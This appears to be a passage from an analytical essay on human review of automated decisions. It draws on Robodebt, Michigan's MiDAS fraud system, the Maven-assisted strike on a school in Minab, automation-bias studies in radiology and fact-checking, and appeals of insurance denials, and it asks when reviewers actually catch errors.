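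The New Daily (2023) reported that the responsible minister put the number of victims at 433,000. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives a slightly different total of 443,000 people, with A$1.7 billion in debts raised against them. An error rate for individual debts wouldn't mean much, because the method itself was unlawful. A debt based only on averaging had no valid basis, even if the person did owe something.

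From 2020, several years late, the government refunded the money it had taken and cancelled the remaining debts. Other harm could not be undone. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a finding Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Around 400,000 people received compensation in late 2022, on top of refunds, but 54% of them got less than A$300 and one in four got less than A$50, according to Money magazine. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

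Michigan's MiDAS system began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. When it found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could treat that as fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and it could take the debt out of wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline had passed.

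Michigan later reviewed 62,784 of these fraud findings, and Charette (2018) reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Of the 40,195 findings that the software made alone, 85% were wrong. (The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.) Of the 22,589 findings with some staff involvement, 44% were wrong, so involving staff didn't make a finding reliable. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how many errors staff caught, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

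The state stopped issuing findings by software alone in 2015 and finished its review in 2017, nearly four years after the first accusations. It refunded about $21 million, but refunds couldn't reverse a bankruptcy or an eviction. Claimants sued for compensation, and in 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

In the loss formula, a right of appeal raises u only for people who appeal and win in time. If every appeal succeeded at once but only one wrongly accused person in five appealed, u would be 0.2. Both governments also collected money before anyone had settled whether the person owed it, so the daily harm kept adding up. Suspending collection during appeals could have reduced that harm. The tribunal had identified the fault in Robodebt long before 2019. If one successful appeal had obliged the government to recheck every debt calculated by the same method, the appeals would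 have helped people who never filed one.

### Making errors easier to undo instead of reviewing them

An organisation that can't afford to review everything may be able to make its errors less harmful. For the bank, the average loss per freeze with no precautions is 2% of $725, or $14.50. A review gate reduces the total cost to $13.35, including $4 for the reviewer. Prompt notice to customers, which raises u to 0.99, reduces it to $5.95 plus the cost of the notices. Doing both costs $7.84 plus the notices, because the $4 review now costs more than the losses it prevents. With these figures, notice alone is the bank's best option unless notices cost more than $7.40 each.

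Notifying customers works only if they can act on the notice, so the bank needs staff who answer the phone and can lift a freeze. These staff cost money too, although they review only the cases where someone objects. But people who are ill, travelling or unable to read the message don't call, and they may have the most to lose.

A delay before an output takes effect gives people time to object before it does harm. Some email programs hold a message for several seconds so that the sender can cancel it. Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A benefit office could notify people of a debt a month before collecting it. Delay suits decisions where the people who benefit from a correct output can easily wait a few days. It doesn't suit freezing an account over suspected fraud, because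 a bank that warned the customer an hour in advance would also warn any thief who had control of the customer's phone.

Staged release limits how many people an error can reach. Software companies commonly give an update to a small share of users first, watch for trouble, and extend it if nothing goes wrong. The bank's faulty update froze a thousand seasonal workers' accounts. If the bank had first released it to a random 5% of accounts, it would have frozen about 50, and the engineers could have withdrawn it before it reached the rest. A staged release protects people only from errors that show up during the trial. An update released in November might cause no trouble until June, when farms start hiring.

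Undo functions work best when designers build them in before anything goes wrong. A database can mark a record as deleted and keep it for a month instead of erasing it. Some actions have no reversible version, which is a particular problem for AI agents that send messages or move money. Often, though, a milder action achieves most of the purpose. The bank could block new payees and large transfers but let rent, wages and grocery purchases go through. If that cut the daily harm from $20 to $5 and the permanent loss from $5,000 to $1,000, L would fall from $725 to $190, far below the point where review is worth its cost. Thieves would steal a little more, and the bank would have to weigh that against the saving.

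Mandatory review makes the organisation responsible for finding errors, whereas notifying people of a decision and letting them reverse it later often leaves that work to the people harmed. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this when it made welfare recipients search for old payslips to challenge automated debts. An organisation that doesn't have to do this work has little reason to make errors easier to correct.

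### Irreversible decisions made at speed

None of these measures helps once a missile has hit the wrong building. The chance of timely reversal, u, is zero, so the loss is P, and all protection has to come before the strike. The United States faced this problem on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Maven came out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons.

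The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll at the school as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 people, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Naharnet, 2026).

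American databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but that information was years out of date. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation into how the error went uncorrected. Walls appear to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

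People disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The compound had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to miss them.

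Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review later told Bloomberg that they also blamed stale intelligence and old imagery, but added that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on Maven. Some users expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. Staff entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

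In all of these accounts, the record was wrong before Maven processed it. They differ on whether people would have checked that record more carefully without the software. Bloomberg's sources worked on the review and spoke six months after the first reports, so their version deserves more weight. But they were anonymous, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Everyone involved also has a motive to shift the blame, officials to a contractor and the contractor to its customer's data.

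Another report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), complicates the claim that users trusted the software too much. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", people ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. If the alerts covered the Minab record, staff went ahead despite having the warning they needed, and the remedy would be to block a strike until someone has dealt with its alerts. If the alerts didn't cover it, staff may have been relying on a check that didn't exist, and the remedy would be to build one and tell users what it covers.

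Either way, the military already had some human review. Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide on strikes, and Albergotti describes another human check of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. But a reviewer with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. To catch the error, somebody had to compare the record with a recent image or look the place up. Many people worked at once and had prepared much of the target list in advance, but Bloomberg's sources said the pace of a thousand targets in a day left less time for extra confirmation. The Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of any such team in the Defense Department reviewed the site before the launch.

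Speed is sometimes unavoidable. O'Connor compares Minab with the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. That crew had no AI, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. But the crew thought an enemy aircraft was approaching, so waiting also seemed to risk lives. At Minab, the target was a building that had stood in the same place for years and would still have been there later. Planners could argue that striking everything at once preserved surprise and stopped the enemy from regrouping, so delay could be harmful even for fixed targets. They could still have moved unverified sites to the second day. The information that would have saved the school was on the internet, so by the reasoning of Arrow and Fisher, a short wait was worth a great deal.

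United Nations investigators found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it had committed a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that he thought Iran was responsible.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't learn from them. Assessing a strike can't undo it, but may prevent a similar mistake. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab.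 The software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and staff follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, so an outdated entry stays there until a person changes it.

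## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

The bank example assumes that the reviewer catches 60% of wrong freezes. In experiments, reviewers caught from about 20% to more than 60% of the software's errors. They caught the fewest when they were inexperienced and trusted the software, and the most when they were better at the task than the software or knew something it didn't.

Few researchers report a catch rate directly. Most compare how often an AI is right on its own with how often people are right after seeing its answer. The change in accuracy is the share of outputs that people corrected minus the share that they changed from right to wrong.

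### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

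| Reader's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. For comparison, the bank's reviewer needed about 44.5% to break even. The middle column shows that readers also wrongly overrode nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. The suggestions alone would have been right for 70% of the 40 images. The rates in the table imply about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. By this count, the very experienced readers barely improved on the suggestions and the others made the results worse. This count is strict because a reader who picks a neighbouring category is counted as wrong even if the patient would get the same treatment.

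*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals because the system was simulated and so many of its suggestions were wrong. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how the same people would have done unaided.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans unremarkable without its help but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 46.7%. It stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers, but each group supplied only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that false alarms don't influence experts.

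Warning people about the software may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could combine accuracy scores, error rates and quality ratings. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

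An organisation deciding whether to add a human reviewer to its AI needs to know which of them is better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed experiments in almost all of which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a reviewer does. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

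The results varied widely between experiments, and most came from laboratory tasks with AI that is now more than three years old. Losses appeared in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as reviewers do when they approve or reject an output. Tasks where people wrote or designed something showed an average gain, but there were too few experiments to rule out chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for organisations that expect explanations to make weak reviewers good.

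In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 old patient records, a task close to their ordinary work. Some readings came with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

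The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to those predictions but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Access to the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

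The best rule for combining each radiologist's judgement with the AI's would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the radiologists' failure to benefit from the AI to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. A faint shadow on the X-ray could lead both to the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgements.

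This seems to contradict the mammography experiment, where readers trusted the suggestions too much, but those readers also rejected many correct suggestions. In both experiments, reviewers had trouble telling good advice from bad. Urging them to be more sceptical in general would lead them to catch more errors but also to wrongly override more correct suggestions.

Results were similar when people checked facts with help from a language model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people online to judge whether statements were true. Participants had a link to a web search and saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. In the first round, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements. A second round with different people compared several arrangements. The table compares the results with those from two tasks in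 an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person who saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Checking statements with GPT-4o | 73.3% | 68.9% | 73.5% in the first round, 72.3% in the second |

With the hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors per 100 cases than they removed. With the birds, they reduced errors from 27 per 100 to 10, so they must have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so a company can't tell from its software's error rate alone whether review will help.

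The near-tie in the fact-checking experiment combined two opposite effects. When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it, but they often didn't, mainly because they overestimated their own ability. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They suspect that professionals are different, since the radiologists understood their own abilities fairly well but gave the AI too little weight.

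### Reviewers who caught the software's mistakes

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the chance of outcomes such as a child's removal from home. In the highest-risk cases, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. After the county began using the score in August 2016, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

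*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to see whether the workers noticed the errors. It compared the scores on the screen with scores recalculated from the right inputs. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated the highest-risk cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Most of these extra investigations seem to have been justified. Over half of the investigated cases with too low a score led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

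Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the software wrongly put in the highest-risk group, compared with 34% of all the cases it put there, so they rejected wrong labels only somewhat more often than right ones. Rejecting a right label wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the county expected workers to weigh what the caller said and other information the score left out. In the study, a wrong score is one that differs from the model's intended output, and many of the differences were small. The study shows that experienced people can notice faulty inputs, which is easier than noticing that a model working as designed has misjudged a family.

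The evidence on judges given risk scores is more mixed. In research summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges differed widely in how often they followed the scores, and the tools reduced jailing by less than reformers had hoped or not at all. A study of bail in Kentucky found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human errors had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

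People sometimes make more accurate decisions than an algorithm would, although Huq's examples included probation officers whose overrides made predictions worse. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that a risk tool didn't make a judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the tool would have made the decisions less accurate. Such comparisons are hard to make because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

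### Why better AI can make reviewers worse

If an organisation switches to a more accurate AI, the same reviewers may lower accuracy instead of raising it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect for fact-checking with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If a person saw its estimate and decided every case, accuracy would fall by 3.4 percentage points to 83.0%. By the same method, human decisions added 0.8 points to GPT-4o's accuracy. People did worse than the AI on statements it was confident about, and Sol is confident about more statements.

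People might defer more to a model they knew to be better, which would reduce the loss. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than 86.4%, which leaves reviewers even less to correct.

Reviewers may also try less hard. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on statements that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. The reduced effort did little damage there, but it may have done more in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment, in which recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those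 with low-quality AI or none.

Better software also makes errors rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when one in 100 did. Reader studies tend to use a far higher share of abnormal cases than a clinic sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for instance, used one mammogram with cancer for every healthy one. Such studies may overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch when software is wrong once in a thousand cases.

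Rewarding vigilance also gets more expensive as errors get rarer, as Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have argued about contracts for people who supervise AI. In an invented example, checking a freeze carefully costs the bank's reviewer $1 more in effort than approving it unchecked. The bank can't see how carefully anyone looks, so it pays a bonus for every case that doesn't lead to a justified complaint. If 2% of freezes are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 60% of those, a careful reviewer gets justified complaints in 0.8% of cases and a careless one in 2%. Care raises the chance of a bonus by only 1.2 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $83 per case to make the effort worthwhile. If the software improves until 0.2% of freezes are wrong, the bonus has to be at least $833.

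No bank would pay that. It would rely on professional pride, on the threat of dismissal or on some way of observing care directly.

### More outputs than reviewers can read

AI can also produce work faster than an organisation can hire people to check it. *Flow-by-Flow* multiplies the number of outputs by the time needed to review each one and compares the result with the reviewers' available hours. If the workload grows by 30% a year, twice as many reviewers would fall behind only 2.6 years later.

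Some institutions may already be under this strain. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Earlier research suggests that this strain will weaken review. After promotions that left them fewer hours per application, patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

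An overloaded organisation may not notice that its reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors. Suppose the bank's reviewers handle 1,000 freezes, of which 20 are wrong, and catch 12. Then the number of freezes doubles, and the rush halves their catch rate from 60% to 30%. They again catch 12 wrong freezes, but now out of 40. The number of logged corrections is the same, while the number of missed errors has risen from 8 to 28.

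The growth rates in this model are assumptions. The argument applies best where anyone can submit work, as with patents, lawsuits and academic papers. A hospital's radiologists have some protection because the number of scans depends on the number of patients. The bank is in between, since it has a limited number of customers, but a small change to the software's threshold can double the number of recommended freezes overnight.

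### Do oversight rules ask for the impossible?

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. In 2022 he concluded from evidence of this kind that the policies rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes without adding as many of their own, which people mostly can't do. He argued that such policies also do harm by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to a dubious algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether to use the algorithm at all.

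Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

The reviewer can also end up taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, quoted in the European Union briefing, a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". If the bank expects each reviewer to clear 300 freezes in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each one. If a wrong freeze then ruins a builder, the file will show that a reviewer approved it, but not who set the quota or who decided that the reviewer needn't see the builder's payroll history.

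Blame can distort reviews. If the bank punishes a reviewer for releasing an account to a thief but excuses one who agreed with the software, reviewers are safest agreeing with the software.

Green's objection is strongest against rules that require human review without any test of whether it helps, and weaker as a claim about what people can do. The people classifying birds removed most of the AI's errors, and the Allegheny call workers often noticed when a score was too low. Even if reviewers perform poorly on average, review can still matter to someone like Catherine Taylor, whose problem was a mistaken record that one careful official could correct. Defenders of oversight can accept Green's demand for evidence and reply that organisations should design the reviewer's job to produce it.

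### What does effective review need?

The European Union briefing recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, training, expertise and authority, and audit the results. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much more thoroughly than others.

Competence is the best-supported factor in whether reviewers catch errors. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners in both imaging experiments, and across the studies in the meta-analysis, people improved on the AI's results only where they performed better than it did. Before requiring review, an organisation can test its staff on a sample of cases without the AI's answers. If they do much worse than the software, they are unlikely to improve on its results unless they have evidence that it lacks. De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the Allegheny workers' years of deciding cases without a score,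 and note that nobody knows whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

Most evidence on how review time affects accuracy is indirect. The patent examiners' record suggests that shorter reviews are worse, and earlier studies link time pressure to automation bias. But extra time helps only if the reviewer has information to examine.

In the radiology experiment, clinical history improved accuracy. In Allegheny County, workers heard the call and could open the records behind the score, so they could see the correct history even when the software was using the wrong one. They saw no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

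Reviewers plausibly catch more errors when they have the authority to override the AI, but this has hardly been tested. Workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the highest scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, and the researchers consider this freedom important. But every worker had the same freedom, so the study can't show how much difference it made. An experiment could vary how much effort an override takes, for example by requiring half of the reviewers to write a justification.

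#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's output can't influence a reviewer's initial opinion if the reviewer forms it before seeing that output. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton describes a mammography study in which software sorted images into normal, uncertain and probably cancerous. Radiologists read the last two groups without knowing which was which. If a radiologist found nothing in an image that the software had classified as probably cancerous, a warning appeared and somebody looked again. This reduced both missed cancers and false alarms. However, the study tested the sorting, blind reading and warning together, so it doesn't show how much the blind reading contributed.

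The fact-checking experiment came closer to isolating the effect of showing people the AI's answer. In two setups, the software decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Accuracy was 74.9% when those people saw the AI's estimate and 74.7% when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hiding the estimate therefore had no clear effect on accuracy, at least for cases where the AI was not confident.

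Reviewers who form their own opinion first may still change it after seeing the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then saw the AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Recording the first opinion at least lets a supervisor see who deferred to the AI and how often that was a mistake.

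Blind review is time-consuming because the reviewer has to do the whole task. This may add little time when a judgement takes as long to check as to make, but it would remove most of the benefit of using software to copy figures from an invoice.

#### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting cases with known errors into their queue. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The bank would mix in invented freezes that are plainly unjustified on a full reading of the file, count how many the reviewers reject, and remove the rest before they affect anyone. It would also need to include freezes known to be right, to measure wrong overrides, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every freeze would get a perfect score.

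The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 70%, which is above the bank's break-even point. If they catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be from about 39% to 78%, and the bank still wouldn't know whether the reviews were worth their cost.

Planted errors also make vigilance cheaper to reward. Suppose one case in 50 contains a planted error and the bank pays reviewers for each one they catch. With the same $1 of effort and 60% catch rate, the payment must still be about $83, but the bank pays it in only 1.2% of cases, so the average cost is about $1 per case instead of $83. Reviewers can't tell which cases are planted, so they have a reason to check every case carefully. They also see errors more often, which may make them less likely to miss real ones.

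These benefits depend on the planted errors resembling the software's own mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal about AI systems that write and test software, suggests checking this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. A result of 1 means the reviewer misses both kinds at the same rate. A higher result means the reviewer and the system tend to fail on the same cases.

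Suppose the bank's reviewers miss 20% of planted errors, but an independent audit finds that they miss 40% of the software's own errors, so the ratio of the two miss rates is 2. The planted test gave a catch rate of 80%, but the reviewers caught only 60% of the software's errors. Perhaps the planted cases involved obvious mix-ups of names, while the software's errors involved unfamiliar patterns of pay that both the software and the reviewers misread.

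Such overlap is common even between people who work separately. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Hiring a reviewer from another department or company therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Reviewers also lose some independence if they read the machine's verdict first, or if they rely on the same outdated record, as the people who checked the Minab target may have done. Ghanem presents the ratio as a way to test these ideas and hasn't yet measured it for human reviewers. The bank could measure it with its planted cases and an audit by people who see neither the software's recommendation nor the reviewer's decision.

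## Who gets a human check when it is optional?

When review is optional, customers, patients or claimants decide which outputs need checking, and the people who ask or pay for a check may not be the ones who received wrong outputs.

### Reviews that people have to ask for

American health insurers must report how often people challenge their decisions. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people. They require advance approval, called prior authorisation, for many expensive treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly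 reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals.

These figures cover decisions made by people as well as by software. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in which 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorisation, but the appeal data don't show which denials involved it. Federal rules also require a health professional to review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity, so an appeal is often a second human review. The data therefore show how people use a right to ask for review, but little about how often AI is wrong.

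People appealed between 11 and 12 of every 100 denials and won about 9 of those appeals. Nobody reconsidered the denials that weren't appealed, about 3.6 million in all. How well appeals work depends heavily on how many of these were wrong, which is unknown. The table counts every successful appeal as a corrected error.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials left standing | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
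|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 100% |
| 10% | About 363,000 | 51% |
| 40% | About 1.45 million | 21% |
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | About 2.93 million | 11.5% |

The top row is hard to believe because whether somebody appeals depends on how ill they are, how much time their doctor has and whether they know they can, as well as on the merits of the case. When four out of five appeals succeed, it would be strange if everyone with a good case had appealed. If even 11% of the unappealed denials were wrong, appeals would have missed more errors than they corrected.

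The bottom row is doubtful too, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. A doctor with a scan that proves the need for surgery will probably appeal, while one who requested something the plan plainly excludes may not. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the original request because, as KFF notes, the request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

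The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded in every year. If the extra appeals had been much weaker than the earlier ones, the success rate should have dropped noticeably. This suggests that some of the denials people would once have not appealed were worth appealing, although the mix of treatments and insurers may also have changed.

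Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. In 2022 people appealed 6.4% of its denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of the appeals. Those two services fit the idea that appeals are stronger where they are rarer.

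Marketplace insurance doesn't fit this pattern. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal website for people who buy their own insurance. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from in-network providers, and customers appealed at least 262,982, or about three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, so only about a third of appeals succeeded. These disputes differ in kind because they concern bills for care the patient has already received. Only 5% of the recorded reasons for denial concerned medical necessity. A quarter were administrative, such as a late or duplicate claim, and a patient has no reason to appeal the denial of a duplicate bill.

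So neither a low appeal rate nor a high success rate on appeal shows how many errors remain. An insurer or regulator could estimate the number by having independent clinicians review a random sample of unappealed denials. If they reviewed 400 and found 80 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 16% and 24%, which would mean at least 580,000 wrong Medicare Advantage denials in a year.

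Many people don't know they can ask for a human review. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Only 34% of people with marketplace insurance knew of this right, compared with 58% of those with Medicare. Customers took at least 5,881 marketplace claims to an outside reviewer in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld on appeal. The right to human intervention in European data protection law also helps only people who use it.

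AI may make it easier to appeal. KFF describes tools, some free and some paid, that draft an appeal letter from the patient's records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. If these tools bring in people who would otherwise have given up, the results of their appeals will provide better evidence about errors that used to go unchallenged. But insurers will also have more letters to answer, and if an insurer uses AI to refuse an appeal, the patient still hasn't had a human review.

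### Reviews for sale

Tax software companies sell a human check before the return goes to the tax authority. As H&R Block's *Tax Pro Review* describes the service, the customer completes a return online and uploads the documents behind it. A tax professional looks for errors and missed deductions, asks for anything that is missing, and signs and files the return once the customer has approved the changes. It typically takes up to three days. Money Crashers' *H&R Block Review* lists these prices for 2025 federal returns:

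| Version of the software | Price without review | Extra for a human review |
|---|---|---|
| Free Online | $0 | $75 |
| Deluxe | $65 | $65 |
| Premium | $105 | $95 |
| Self-Employed | $130 | $95 |

The paid versions cost another $49 for each state return. Unlike the free version, they include live answers from tax professionals.

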